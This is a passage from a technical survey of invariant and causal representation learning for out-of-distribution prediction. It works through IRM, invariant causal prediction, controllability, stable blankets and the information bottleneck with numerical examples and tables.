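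Behnam and Wang (2026) respond in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* by trying to learn the right constraint from data. They start from the same three structures as Wang and Veitch and measure how badly a representation violates the invariance corresponding to each. Their method shifts weight towards the invariance that the representation can satisfy while still predicting the label. It recovered the correct structure on synthetic data and on partly synthetic data with a known causal graph. This is consistent with Kaur and colleagues, because the constraint varies with the dataset.

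The method requires environments that differ in the distribution of X, of X given Y and of Y given X. Without enough variation, the data may fit several structures. In the original two-bit example, where both labels are equally common in every environment, X1 satisfies all three invariances. It is then impossible to tell from the data whether X1 is a cause or an effect of the label, though this matters only when the label frequencies change.

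## When is an invariant representation enough for prediction?

A representation can satisfy the invariance condition and still leave out information that would improve predictions. In the two-bit example, X1 predicts the label equally well everywhere, but X2 is the better guide in both training environments. Whether a representation Z is "enough" could mean three different things:

- Z is sufficient in every environment, so the rest of the input never adds anything.
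- Z is sufficient in at least one environment that could occur.
- Z gives the best accuracy in the environment at hand.

The accuracies in the two-bit example show how these claims come apart:

| Rule | X2 wrong 10% of the time | 20% | 30% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow X1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follow X2 | 90% | 80% | 70% | 50% | 10% |
| Best rule for that environment | 90% | 80% | 75% | 75% | 90% |

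X1 is sufficient only when X2 is wrong exactly half of the time, because X2 is then no better than a coin flip. When X2 is wrong 30% of the time, following X1 is still the most accurate rule, but X1 is not sufficient. X1 is right with probability 0.88 if the two bits agree and 0.56 if they disagree, so X2 still helps to judge how confident a prediction should be.

### A proof of worst-case optimality

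In their comparison of ERM and IRM, Ahuja and colleagues prove that sufficiency in a single environment can be enough to give m(Z) the lowest possible worst-case risk. They use squared loss and make three assumptions:

1. The mean of Y given Z = z is m(z) in every environment.
2. The variance of Y given Z = z is the same number ξ² for every z and in every environment.
3. In some possible environment q, Y is independent of X given Z.

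The proof starts with the risk of m(Z) in an arbitrary environment e:

Rᵉ(m(Z)) = Eᵉ[(Y − m(Z))²] = Eᵉ[Varᵉ(Y | Z)] = ξ².

The second equality uses assumption 1, since the mean squared distance from m(Z) is a variance only if m(Z) is the mean. The third uses assumption 2. The worst-case risk of m(Z) is therefore ξ².

Now take any other predictor f(X), which may use the whole input, and consider its risk in q. Its error Y − f(X) is the sum of Y − m(Z) and m(Z) − f(X). Squaring this sum and averaging gives

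R^q(f) = E^q[(Y − m(Z))²] + E^q[(m(Z) − f(X))²] + 2E^q[(Y − m(Z)) · (m(Z) − f(X))].

The first term is ξ². For the last term, consider only the cases with a particular input x. For these cases m(Z) − f(X) is a constant, because x determines both parts. By assumption 3, the average of Y at x equals its average at the corresponding z, which is m(z). The average of Y − m(Z) at x is therefore zero, and so is the whole last term. This leaves

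R^q(f) = ξ² + E^q[(m(Z) − f(X))²] ≥ ξ².

The worst-case risk of f is at least its risk in q, which is at least ξ². The predictor m(Z) achieves this bound, and any other predictor can match it only by agreeing with m(Z) on almost all inputs that occur in q.

In other environments the last term can be negative, because f can use information about Y that is in X but not in Z. This is how a predictor that follows X2 does better than one based on X1 in the training environments. Environment q must be one in which the predictor might have to work, but it need not be a training environment.

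### What if the unstable feature is never bad enough?

Without assumption 3, the conclusion can be false. Suppose X2's error rate stays between 10% and 20%, both in training and afterwards. Predicting with X2 then has a worst-case error rate of 20%, compared with 25% for X1. Squared loss gives the same ranking. The best predictor for the environment where X2 is wrong 20% of the time has a squared error of 0.53 there and 0.36 where X2 is wrong 10% of the time, while 0.5·X1 has a squared error of 0.75 in every environment.

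Adding one environment where X2 is unrelated to Y reverses the ranking. Predicting Y from X2 now has a worst-case error rate of 50%. No rule can have an error rate below 25% in the new environment, so predicting from X1 gives the lowest possible worst-case error rate.

How unreliable X2 must become before X1 alone is optimal depends on the loss. For error rates, X1 is optimal if X2 can be wrong 25% of the time. Squared loss also depends on how well calibrated the predictor's confidence is, so X2 remains useful at higher error rates. If X2 can be wrong up to 40% of the time, the best predictor from both bits has a worst-case squared error of 0.73, slightly better than the 0.75 for X1 alone. Data from the two training environments look the same in all these cases, so they cannot show whether X1 is the right choice.

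Predicting from Z can be worst-case optimal even if Z is not sufficient in any single environment. A predictor's largest risk is at least its average risk over any group of environments. If we pool equal amounts of data from an environment where X2 is wrong 10% of the time and one where it is wrong 90% of the time, X2 is no better than chance in the pooled data. No predictor can have an average squared error below 0.75 over the two environments, so predicting from X1 is worst-case optimal even though X2 is informative in each of them.

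### Controllability

The fixed variance in assumption 2 is also restrictive. Suppose, in the cow and camel example, that in every country the outline is wrong in 5% of sharp pictures and 25% of blurred ones. Let Z consist of the outline and the picture's sharpness, and let the labels be +1 and −1. The variance of Y given Z is then 0.19 for sharp pictures and 0.75 for blurred ones. In the first country, 90% of pictures are sharp and the background is unrelated to the animal. In the second, all pictures are blurred and the background is wrong 10% of the time.

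Z satisfies the invariance condition and is sufficient in the first country, where m(Z) has a squared error of 0.25. In the second country its error is 0.75. A predictor that relies on the outline in sharp pictures and on the background in blurred ones has errors of about 0.34 and 0.36, so its worst-case error is less than half that of m(Z). Z's sufficiency in the first country only means that no predictor can have an error below 0.25 there, so it doesn't rule out a predictor with a worst-case error below 0.75.

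Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, avoid the problem by requiring more than one such environment. Their *controllability condition* requires every environment e to have a modified version ẽ in which Y is independent of X given Z. They also require the whole distribution of Y given Z to be the same in every environment, though its variance may differ between values of Z.

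If the modification leaves the distribution of Z unchanged, m(Z) has the same risk in each environment e as in its modified version ẽ. No predictor has a lower risk than m(Z) in ẽ, so the worst-case risk of any f is at least that of m(Z). In the example, the second country's modified version would contain only blurred pictures with uninformative backgrounds, on which no predictor has an error below 0.75.

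Koyama and Yamaguchi illustrate the condition with a photograph of a dog on grass. Wind and lighting affect how the dog looks, but a photographer could reproduce both in a studio in front of a green screen. The dog would look the same, and the background would give no information about the label. If the possible environments include such studio pictures, a predictor based on appearance is worst-case optimal. But if animals always appear in their natural habitats, the background is always informative, and using appearance alone is not the best choice. The set of environments can also be too large. If it includes complete darkness, the relation between appearance and label no longer holds, and no reasonable solution exists.

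They describe controllability as necessary, but their theorem proves only that it is sufficient. The pair of environments where X2 is wrong 10% of the time in one and 90% in the other shows that controllability is not necessary.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proved earlier that if the distribution of Y given a subset S of the input variables is the same in every environment, predicting from S is worst-case optimal over all distributions that share this conditional distribution (apart from a technical restriction). Koyama and Yamaguchi point out that the proof requires every environment to have a counterpart in which the remaining variables keep their usual distribution but are independent of both S and Y. For photographs, this means shuffling the backgrounds among the pictures. Controllability includes this as a special case. It also allows the green screen, which changes the distribution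 of backgrounds, and backgrounds that match the animal's outline, as long as they add no information about the label.

The theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues cannot be used to choose between invariant subsets, because the set of distributions over which it guarantees worst-case optimality depends on the subset S. In the two-bit example, the empty subset is invariant, and its prediction of 0 is worst-case optimal over all distributions in which the average label is 0. Many of these distributions cannot occur in the example, since X1 matches the label 75% of the time in every environment.

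### The maximal invariant predictor

To choose among invariant representations, Koyama and Yamaguchi propose the one with the most information about the label:

maximise I(Y; h(X)) over all h for which the distribution of Y given h(X) is the same in every environment.

The mutual information I(Y; h(X)) measures how much h(X) reduces uncertainty about Y. The *maximal invariant predictor* is the invariant representation with the highest mutual information. In the two-bit example this is X1, with 0.19 bits, while the constant and the product X1·X2 have zero.

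Koyama and Yamaguchi prove that the selected predictor is worst-case optimal if some invariant representation satisfies controllability and all invariant representations are functions of a single one. The two-bit example violates the second condition because the invariant representations X1 and X1·X2 together determine the whole input, which is not invariant. The violation is harmless there because X1·X2 is useless for prediction. In the three-valued example of Kamath and colleagues, it matters because the invariant input that predicts better in training can be worthless in an unseen environment.

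### Fully and partially informative features

In their later work on the information bottleneck, Ahuja and colleagues classify problems by how much information about the label Y the invariant features Z contain. The features are *fully informative* if Y is independent of the input X given Z in every environment, and *partially informative* if X provides information about Y beyond what Z provides in at least one environment.

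Most image datasets labelled by people probably have fully informative features, because annotators look at the animal and ignore the background. Blurred pictures are the exception, since annotators who cannot make out the animal may use the background as a clue. The original coloured digits also have only partially informative features. Arjovsky and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels at random and then chose the colours to match the flipped labels, so colour carries information about the label that shape does not. In the covariate-shift version of this dataset, the labels are not flipped and shape is fully informative.

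With fully informative features, m(Z) is the best predictor in every environment, so ignoring the background does not reduce accuracy. However, both ERM and IRM can fail to learn this predictor in classification tasks. When the features are only partially informative, an invariant predictor must be less accurate than the best available predictor in at least one environment.

### Are invariant, causal and worst-case optimal predictors the same?

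According to Ahuja and colleagues, the best predictor based only on the label's causes is invariant and worst-case optimal under many distribution shifts, while other predictors are not. They add in a footnote that invariant features are not always causal. Being causal, being invariant and being worst-case optimal are distinct properties, and earlier examples show some of the differences. When the weather affects both fertiliser and yield, fertiliser is a cause of yield, but its relation to yield changes between countries. A constant can be invariant without being useful. If X2 is never wrong more than 20% of the time, the worst-case optimal predictor uses an unstable feature.

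Even when the causes do satisfy the invariance condition, a predictor may do better by adding other stable features. Suppose that

- Y = X1 + noise
- X2 = Y + noise
- X3 = Y + noise

where the three noises are independent and normal. The first two have variance 1 in every environment, while the noise in X3 changes. The distribution of X1 may change too. X1 and X2 miss Y by independent noises of equal size, so the best prediction from both is (X1 + X2)/2 in every environment. Its mean squared error is 0.5, compared with 1 for the predictor based on the cause alone.

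If some environment replaces X3 with pure noise, all three assumptions of the proof hold for Z = (X1, X2), and (X1 + X2)/2 is worst-case optimal. The predictor that uses only the cause is also invariant, but its worst-case risk is twice as high. This result requires the noise in the equation for Y to stay the same across environments. In the chain of Arjovsky and colleagues, that noise changed, so X2 was not stable.

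*Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019) introduced a general way to construct such a set, called the *stable blanket*. The set contains the direct causes of Y, some of its direct effects, and the other causes of those effects. It leaves out a direct effect if environments alter it directly or influence it by altering another effect of Y. The stable blanket therefore contains every input useful for prediction if environments alter nothing, and only the direct causes of Y if they alter every input directly. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) extends the idea to systems with unobserved variables and feedback loops.

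Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, prove that if no environment alters the equation for Y, predicting from the stable blanket has no higher risk in any environment than predicting from the causes of Y alone. More generally, its risk in each environment is no higher than that of any predictor that avoids the altered effects of Y and everything downstream of them.

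Another test used a physical device, a tunnel with an adjustable light source and several sensors. The task was to predict a binary label derived from one sensor, while an opponent who knew the predictor could change the settings of two other sensors to lower the predictions. A predictor that used all the variables did worst when the opponent had many settings to choose from. Against all but the weakest opponents, the predictor with the lowest error used the light source's settings and two readings that the opponent could not alter. These readings do not cause the label, but probably share a hidden influence with it, such as background light.

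A predictor may even do better by using the altered effects. Kühne and colleagues give an example resembling a medical test. Half of all patients have a disease Y, and two laboratories analyse the test X1. The first laboratory is always right and the second is wrong 10% of the time. The choice of laboratory, X2, may depend on the disease in a way that varies between hospitals. The meaning of a test result then varies too, and the stable blanket is empty. Using it means predicting a probability of 50% for everyone, with a squared error of 0.25 (for labels 0 and 1). But trusting the first laboratory completely and the second 90% gives an error of at most 0.09 in every hospital. Controllability fails here because no hospital can make the test uninformative just by changing where it sends the samples.

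Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, predict Y from stable variables after a calculation that removes the influence of the changing mechanisms. They found that in a graph with the same structure as the laboratory example, using all the stable variables can have a higher worst-case risk than using none. Using them all is optimal if Y has no direct effect on any variable downstream of its altered effects, apart from those altered effects themselves. Otherwise, their method estimates the worst-case risk of each candidate subset by searching for the most harmful change, and selects the subset with the lowest estimate.

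### The cost of ignoring unstable features

In the two-bit example, following X1 is 15 percentage points less accurate than following X2 when X2 is wrong 10% of the time, and 15 points less accurate than reversing X2 when X2 is wrong 90% of the time. In the chain of Arjovsky and colleagues, dropping X2 makes the squared error more than ten times as large.

Kühne and colleagues describe an example from US credit scoring. Some companies sell applicants a place as an authorised user on a stranger's well-kept credit card account. This improves the applicant's credit record but not their ability to repay. In 2007 the score developer FICO announced that its next model would ignore authorised-user accounts, but after warnings that this might be illegal, it only reduced their weight. One analysis found that leaving these accounts out made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but significantly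 reduced accuracy for applicants with two or fewer accounts of their own. Making a predictor more robust can therefore reduce its accuracy mainly for a group about whom little other information exists.

Ignoring an unstable feature can also improve average performance. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues study a linear model in which one input is γ·Y plus noise, and each environment draws its own γ at random. If γ has mean zero, regression on the pooled data has a higher expected error in new environments than regression on the invariant inputs alone. The same is true for a nonzero mean if γ varies enough.

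### Using unstable features after deployment

The worst-case proof applies to a single predictor used in all environments. A method that adapts to each new environment can do better. Jiang and Veitch's ACTIR needs a few labelled examples from the new environment to adapt. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proposes Stable Feature Boosting, which needs only unlabelled examples. It uses predictions from the stable feature as noisy labels to learn how the unstable feature relates to the true label in the new environment.

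Suppose X2 is wrong 90% of the time in a new environment, but we do not know this. The steps are as follows:

1. The stable predictor assigns each case a probability that Y = 1, which is 0.75 if X1 = 1 and 0.25 if X1 = −1.
2. Among cases with X2 = 1, these probabilities average 0.4. This understates how strongly X2 points to the label −1, because the stable predictions are themselves often wrong.
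3. A label drawn at random with these probabilities would be correct in 62.5% of cases, for either true label. We can calculate this figure from the stable predictions alone if they are calibrated.
4. If p is the true probability that Y = 1 given X2 = 1, the average in step 2 must equal 0.625·p + 0.375·(1 − p). Solving for p gives 0.1, which is correct.
5. For a case where both bits are 1, the odds from X1 are 3 and the odds from X2 are 1/9. Multiplying them, and dividing by the overall odds of 1, gives 1/3, or a probability of 0.25.

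The result is exactly the best prediction for this environment. Step 4 makes the same kind of correction as the confusion-matrix method for label shift, but separately for each value of X2.

The method requires that the distribution of Y given the stable feature be the same in the new environment, that the stable feature be informative there, and that the two features be independent given Y. The stable predictor can be very weak, but a weaker one requires more unlabelled data. Independence given Y matters because step 4 assumes that the stable predictions are equally reliable for all values of X2. If Y were the product of two independent, balanced bits, neither bit alone would help predict Y, so the method could not learn from the stable predictions how to use the other bit.

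On artificial data with the same set-up as Jiang and Veitch's, Stable Feature Boosting was 89% accurate in the test environment without any labels from it, the same accuracy as ACTIR achieved with ten labels. On coloured digits it reached 88%, close to the 90% of a model trained on labelled test data, while its stable predictor alone reached 71%. It also reached 89% on artificial data where the stable feature directly influenced the unstable one, which violates the assumption that the two are independent given Y. The violation may have been too weak in the test environment to affect accuracy.

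The gains on real images were again smaller. On PACS, adaptation raised the stable predictor's accuracy by between two and three percentage points on each style. On Camelyon17, all methods, including ERM, performed about equally well after proper tuning, so tuning may explain part of the advantage that Jiang and Veitch reported for ACTIR there.

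## Can a few training environments reveal such a representation?

A learner does not know which representation is stable and has to find one from the training environments alone. With a single training environment, every representation satisfies the invariance condition, because there is no other environment to compare it with. Each additional environment can rule out candidates, but a representation that satisfies the condition in all the training environments may still violate it in an unseen one. Any guarantee for unseen environments therefore also needs an assumption about how environments may differ.

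### Testing subsets of the inputs

If the inputs are a modest number of meaningful variables, a method can test every subset of them. Invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters and colleagues, has three steps:

1. For each subset of the inputs, regress the label on that subset and test whether the coefficients and the spread of the residuals are the same in every training environment.
2. Accept the subset unless the test rejects it at a chosen level, such as 5%.
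3. Report only the inputs that all accepted subsets have in common.

The third step protects against false claims. If the true causes of the label satisfy the condition, the test accepts the set of true causes with a probability of at least 95%. When it does, every input common to all accepted subsets must be a true cause. This guarantee depends only on the test of the set of true causes, so it needs no correction for the number of subsets tested.

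The price is caution, as a small example shows. Let Y = X1 + noise and X2 = Y + noise, where X1 and both noises are independent and normal with variance 1. A second environment raises the variance of X1, the variance of the noise in X2, or both, from 1 to 4. With unlimited data, the tests give these results:

| What changes | Accepted subsets | Common to all of them | Accepted subset with the lowest error |
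|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All four | None | X1 and X2 |
| Variance of X1 | X1; X1 and X2 | X1 | X1 and X2 |
| Noise in X2 | Empty set; X1 | None | X1 |
| Both | X1 | X1 | X1 |

In the third row, the label has the same distribution in both environments, so the empty set passes the invariance test. Invariant causal prediction then returns no causes, even though the data show that X2 is unstable.

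Rojas-Carulla and colleagues want to predict rather than discover causes, so they choose the accepted subset with the lowest error on held-out training data, as in the last column. This rule uses more of the available information but is riskier. In the second row it selects both inputs and predicts (X1 + X2)/2, because the training data show no sign that X2 is unstable. If the noise in X2 has variance v in a new environment, this predictor has a mean squared error of (1 + v)/4, which is 0.5 when v = 1 but exceeds the error of X1 alone when v is above 3.

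Their simulations confirm that the method excludes only inputs whose relation to the label shifts between training environments. Non-causal inputs that no training environment had altered usually stayed in the selected subset. In another simulation, with six inputs, the method needed more than five training environments to predict as well as a model given the true causes.

The number of environments that invariant causal prediction needs depends on which variables they alter. Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear models with normal noise, the method finds all the causes of the label if each input is altered on its own in some environment. A single altered environment is enough if the alteration affects a cause that depends directly on all the other causes, unless the coefficients happen to cancel. Altering an effect of the label only rules out that effect as a cause, and altering a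 variable unrelated to everything else reveals nothing.

### The cost of searching

With p inputs there are 2^p subsets. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues needed 1.6 seconds to search all subsets of 10 inputs. At the same speed per subset, 30 inputs would take about 19 days. They therefore also tried a greedy search, which adds or removes one input at a time. It took 1.2 seconds for 30 inputs but is not guaranteed to find an invariant subset.

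Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) show in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that probably no algorithm can avoid this problem in general. They consider two environments with only linear relations and give the algorithm the exact variances and covariances, so sampling error plays no role. The algorithm only has to decide whether some non-empty subset of the variables has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both environments. Checking one given subset is easy, but deciding whether any such subset exists is NP-hard, which they prove by translating 3SAT, a standard problem about making a logical formula true, into this question. Unless P = NP, every algorithm therefore needs more than polynomial time on some instances.

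Finding the right subset remains NP-hard even when every subset that includes a misleading input has different coefficients in the two environments, so that the environments determine the answer. Gu and colleagues show that predicting accurately without identifying the subset is also hard. Some methods need little data, but they search exponentially many subsets.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and particular problems may be much easier. For such cases, Gu and colleagues propose ordinary least squares with a penalty on each coefficient. The penalty is larger for inputs that make predictions vary more between environments, and the method estimates this variation from small groups of inputs. If the inputs have a suitably simple structure, a strong penalty recovers the causal coefficients with a reasonable amount of computation. Weaker penalties give solutions between the causal one and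 ordinary least squares, much as in anchor regression.

### How many environments does a linear representation need?

Where selecting single inputs makes little sense, as with pixels, a representation has to combine them. Arjovsky and colleagues study linear combinations. They assume that the input X consists of d numbers, which are a linear mixture of stable features Z1 and other features Z2, and that the label is a linear function of Z1 plus noise. The noise has mean zero and is independent of Z1, but may be related to Z2 in any way. A linear representation of *rank* r keeps r independent combinations of the d numbers. They prove that if one linear predictor on such a representation is optimal in every training environment, it is also optimal in every other environment, provided the training environments are in *general position*.

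General position requires the environments to differ in enough ways. For a linear predictor, the average products of its residual with each of the d inputs form a vector of d numbers in each environment. If the predictor is optimal in every environment on a representation of rank r, its residual is uncorrelated with the r linear combinations of inputs that make up the representation, so all the vectors lie in the same space of d − r dimensions. General position means that, for any predictor other than the correct one based on Z1, the vectors from the training environments span more than d − r dimensions, so an incorrect predictor cannot be optimal in all of them.

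The definition also requires the number of training environments to exceed

d − r + d/r.

For d = 10, this threshold is 19 if r = 1, 13 if r = 2 and 7 if r = 5. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that when the number of environments exceeds the threshold, the requirement on dimensions holds for almost every collection of environments. But two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, so they count as a single environment.

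A representation that keeps more combinations needs fewer environments, but Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) object in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that nothing in the IRM objective favours a high rank. The threshold is sufficient but not necessary. Arjovsky and colleagues ran a synthetic experiment with d = 20 and three training environments, and IRM came close to the correct weights even though the threshold would be 12 for r = 10. They suspect that in many problems no misleading representation can satisfy the condition even in two environments, but they could not extend the theorem to non-linear representations.

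### Too few environments in a linear model

Rosenfeld and colleagues find exactly how many training environments IRM needs in a simple classification model. The label Y is +1 or −1, with the same frequencies in every environment. Given Y, the stable features are normal with mean Y·μ, where μ is the same in every environment. The unstable features are normal with mean Y·μᵉ, where μᵉ depends on the environment. The learner observes a linear mixture of all these features. If there are k unstable features, IRM finds the best stable predictor when it has more than k training environments. With k or fewer, it relies on unstable features.

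An example with two unstable features shows why. Let all features have variance 1, and let μᵉ be (2, 1) in one training environment and (1, 2) in the other. Each unstable feature has a different relation to the label in the two environments. But their sum has mean 3Y and variance 2 in both, so the sum satisfies the invariance condition. Suppose there is also one stable feature with mean Y. The accuracies are then:

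| Features used | Both training environments | New environment with μᵉ = (−2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable feature | 84% | 84% |
| Sum of the unstable features | 98% | 2% |
| Both | 99% | 7% |

IRM chooses the invariant representation with the lowest training risk, which is in the last row. If a third training environment with μᵉ = (2, 2) were added, the sum would no longer be invariant, because its mean there is 4Y. No other combination of the two unstable features would be invariant across all three environments.

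Rosenfeld and colleagues also showed that, with too few environments, a predictor based only on unstable features can satisfy the IRM condition and beat the best stable predictor in training, as the second row illustrates. They expect real images to have far more unstable features than there are training environments, which would make the favourable case rare.

### Nearly invariant, but only near the training data

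For non-linear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that appears almost perfectly invariant in the training environments but behaves like ERM in other environments. The label and features arise as before, but the learner may use any function of the input. The construction relies on the fact that, in high dimensions, nearly all examples lie at about the same distance from the mean for their label and environment. With 100 unstable features, each with variance 1, that distance is about 10.

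The predictor uses only the stable features when the unstable features lie within a certain distance of one of the training means. Otherwise it uses all features, weighted as ERM would weight them. With a distance of about 14, at most four in a million training examples fall outside, so the penalty for violating the IRM condition is tiny. The ERM rule has a lower training risk on those few examples, so the combined predictor can look better than the truly stable one.

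In a new environment whose means lie 30 units from all the training means, almost all examples fall outside the regions around the training means, so the predictor behaves like ERM. If the relation between the unstable features and the label is reversed strongly enough there, the predictor is wrong on about 97% of examples. Additional training environments rule out this behaviour only near their own means.

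The theorem shows that such a predictor exists but does not show that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the example depends on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise where the training data lie. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that if the training environments covered all possible environments, ERM would do about as well as IRM. The same conclusion does not follow if only the inputs overlap. In the two-bit example, every input occurs in both training environments, but ERM still fails when X2 is wrong 90% of the time, while the predictor based on X1 does not.

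### When a narrow range of environments is enough

Kamath and colleagues prove that two training environments with different error rates of X2 always suffice to identify the invariant representations in the two-bit example. This is because the average label in any group of inputs is a ratio of two linear functions of the error rate, and such a ratio is either constant or never takes the same value twice. So if the average label in a group is the same at error rates of 10% and 20%, it is also the same at 90%.

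Kamath and colleagues then ask when this reasoning extends to other families of environments that depend on a parameter θ. It is not enough for the distribution to change continuously with θ. In one family they construct, even training on all of the infinitely many environments with θ below 1/4 does not reveal the correct invariances. A relation can stay constant up to some value of θ and change beyond it, just as a camera can work perfectly for a year and then slowly deteriorate.

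The proposed condition is that the probabilities are *analytic* functions of θ, which means that a power series describes them around every point. The behaviour of an analytic function on a short interval determines it everywhere, so a relation that is constant over a small range of θ must be constant over the whole range. If inputs and labels take finitely many values, almost any two training environments identify all the invariant representations. The exceptions are pairs where a relation that varies with θ happens to match. For example, an average label that depends on (θ − 0.5)² is the same at θ = 0.3 and θ = 0.7. For the version of IRM with a linear classifier, the proof requires infinitely many training environments.

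These results assume unlimited data. In principle, a learner can learn as much from error rates of 10% and 11% as from rates of 10% and 20%. But it needs about 7,500 examples from each environment for the one-point difference to be twice its standard error, and about 100 for the ten-point difference.

Sampling error also causes the opposite problem, because a stable relation never looks exactly constant in a sample. Kamath and colleagues take three environments in which X1 is wrong 25% of the time and change the error rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similar small changes to X2. No informative predictor then satisfies the condition of linear IRM exactly, so the method predicts 0 for every input. A practical method has to tolerate small violations, as statistical tests do, but this also lets in features that are slightly unstable in training and may be very unstable elsewhere. More data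 from the same environments reduces only part of the uncertainty. *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026) proposes a bound that includes the distance between training and test environments, however many examples there are.

### Perfect classifiers that disagree elsewhere

Classification has a difficulty of its own when the stable features are fully informative, so that the rest of the input adds nothing about the label. Ahuja and colleagues, in their work on the information bottleneck, give an example with two inputs that are each 0 or 1. The stable input x1 always equals the label. The spurious input x2 usually agrees with x1, at a rate that depends on the environment. Consider linear classifiers that predict 1 if

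a·(x1 − ½) + b·(x2 − ½) > 0.

Whenever a is larger than the absolute value of b, the first term determines the sign and the classifier makes no mistakes. Infinitely many pairs of weights meet this requirement, and all of them satisfy the IRM condition for error rates, since no classifier can do better than zero errors in any environment. Adding more environments of the same kind, even infinitely many, does not rule out any of these pairs.

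All these classifiers make the same predictions on the four possible inputs, so the choice between them matters only if new values occur. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, an input with x1 = 0 and x2 = 3 gives −0.5 + 1.25 = 0.75, and the classifier wrongly predicts 1. The predictions are correct for every value of x2 only if b = 0.

If the stable features take values not seen in training, the problem may have no solution. Suppose an outline score is below 0.3 for every cow in the training data and above 0.7 for every camel. Cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.6 fit equally well, and either could be the true one. In a country where every animal scores 0.5, choosing the wrong one would misclassify every animal. Ahuja and colleagues prove more generally that, in linear classification, every deterministic algorithm fails in some possible environment if the training values of the stable features are bounded and leave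 a gap around the true boundary. This problem doesn't arise in the same way in linear regression, because a slope estimated in one range also applies outside it, whereas class labels only indicate which side of the boundary each example is on.

A guarantee for classification therefore needs *support overlap*, meaning that new environments contain only values of the stable features that occurred in training. If new environments also contain only combinations of stable and spurious features that occurred in training, both ERM and IRM succeed, even if their classifiers put some weight on spurious features. If the spurious features can take new values, both methods can fail.

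### The information bottleneck

Ahuja and colleagues propose a remedy for the case where only the stable features overlap. The *information bottleneck* is the principle that a representation should keep what is relevant to the label and as little else as possible. They measure how much a representation keeps by its entropy. Suppose x1 and x2 in the two-input example agree 90% of the time. A representation that keeps both has an entropy of 1.47 bits, while one that keeps either alone has 1 bit. Only x1 predicts the label without error on its own, so the bottleneck selects x1.

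The bottleneck alone can select the wrong feature. Suppose the label depends on whether two stable bits differ, with 25% of labels flipped at random. A spurious bit copies the final label with an error rate of 10% in one environment and 20% in another. The spurious bit is simpler than the pair of stable bits and more accurate in training, so the bottleneck favours it. The invariance condition rules it out because its error rate differs between the environments.

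Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine the two principles. Their method chooses the invariant predictor with the lowest-entropy output among those with sufficiently low training risk. They prove that it succeeds when the stable features are fully informative, if these features overlap and the spurious features are a linear function of them plus bounded noise. It also succeeds in linear regression with partially informative features, given more than 2d environments in general position. ERM with a bottleneck succeeds only in the first setting, and IRM without a bottleneck succeeds only in the second.

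In practice they penalise the variance of the predictor's output, which is easier to compute than its entropy. The penalty also speeds up learning. Without it, gradient descent on the example eventually drives b/a to zero, but the ratio is still at least 0.09 when the penalised version has brought it below 0.001.

On small artificial classification problems, the test error rates were as follows:

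| Stable features | Training environments | ERM | IRM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informative | 3 | 42% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Fully informative | 6 | 37% | 46% | 2% | 43% |
| Partially informative | 3 | 48% | 48% | 49% | 48% |
| Partially informative | 6 | 33% | 14% | 26% | 19% |

The first two rows support using the bottleneck, and the last two show how much IRM's performance can depend on the number of environments. The combined method is less dependable than the theory suggests, since it did little better than IRM alone in the second row. Ahuja and colleagues attribute similar weak results elsewhere to the tuning of the two penalties. The results in the last row also varied widely between runs.

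### When nobody has labelled the environments

All these methods require a record of which environment each example comes from, and many datasets lack one. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, but the standard version deliberately mixes them. Shuffling makes the training and test data more alike, but it also removes the evidence about what is stable across writers.

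Merging environments preserves the guarantee of invariant causal prediction, because if the distribution of the label given its causes is the same in two environments, it is also the same in their mixture. Peters and colleagues describe merging as a trade-off, because each test has more data but there are fewer differences between environments to exploit. In the two-bit example, merging the two training environments leaves one environment where X2 is wrong 15% of the time, so nothing distinguishes X2 from a stable feature.

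Splitting a single dataset into artificial environments is riskier. Peters and colleagues show that the split is valid if it uses a variable that the label does not influence, directly or indirectly, such as one recorded before the label was determined. Such a split leaves the distribution of the label given its causes unchanged, although the groups may not differ enough to identify the causes. Splitting by an effect of the label can destroy the invariance. If X2 is such an effect and the merged data are split by its value, the average label given X1 = 1 is 0.89 in one group and −0.31 in the other. A method that compared these groups would reject X1, the stable feature.

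An algorithm could also search for groups between which some relation changes as much as possible. If it splits the merged two-bit data by whether X2 matches the label, the relation between X2 and the label reverses between the groups, while the average label given X1 = 1 is 0.5 in both, so the method correctly keeps X1. But if it splits the data by whether X1 matches the label, X1 looks unstable and the average label given X2 = 1 is 0.7 in both groups, so the method wrongly keeps X2. Nothing in the merged data favours either split, so choosing between them requires knowledge about which feature is likely to be spurious.

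## How do training methods try to enforce the condition?

Even with labelled environments, a training method must express the invariance condition as a quantity that gradient descent can reduce. IRM minimises the total training risk over a representation Φ and a classifier w, subject to w being optimal in every training environment. Solving this nested problem exactly would mean refitting a classifier for each environment whenever Φ changes, which is impractical for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the restriction with a penalty for how far w is from optimal in each environment.

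### From two nested problems to IRMv1

The obvious penalty is the squared distance between w and the best classifier for environment e. The chain X1 → Y → X2 shows why it fails. Take the environment with σ² = 10, let Φ(X) = (X1, c·X2), and let w = (1, 0), so that the prediction is X1. If c = 0, the representation drops X2, w is optimal, and the distance is zero. For any other c, least squares puts a weight of 0.09 on X1 and 0.91 on X2, however small c is. To achieve this, the best classifier must multiply the second component by 0.91/c. The squared distance is therefore

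0.83 + 0.83/c²,

which is 1.65 at c = 1, about 83 at c = 0.1 and about 8,300 at c = 0.01. The penalty rises without limit as the representation approaches the right one, then jumps to zero at c = 0. Gradient descent would move away from the solution.

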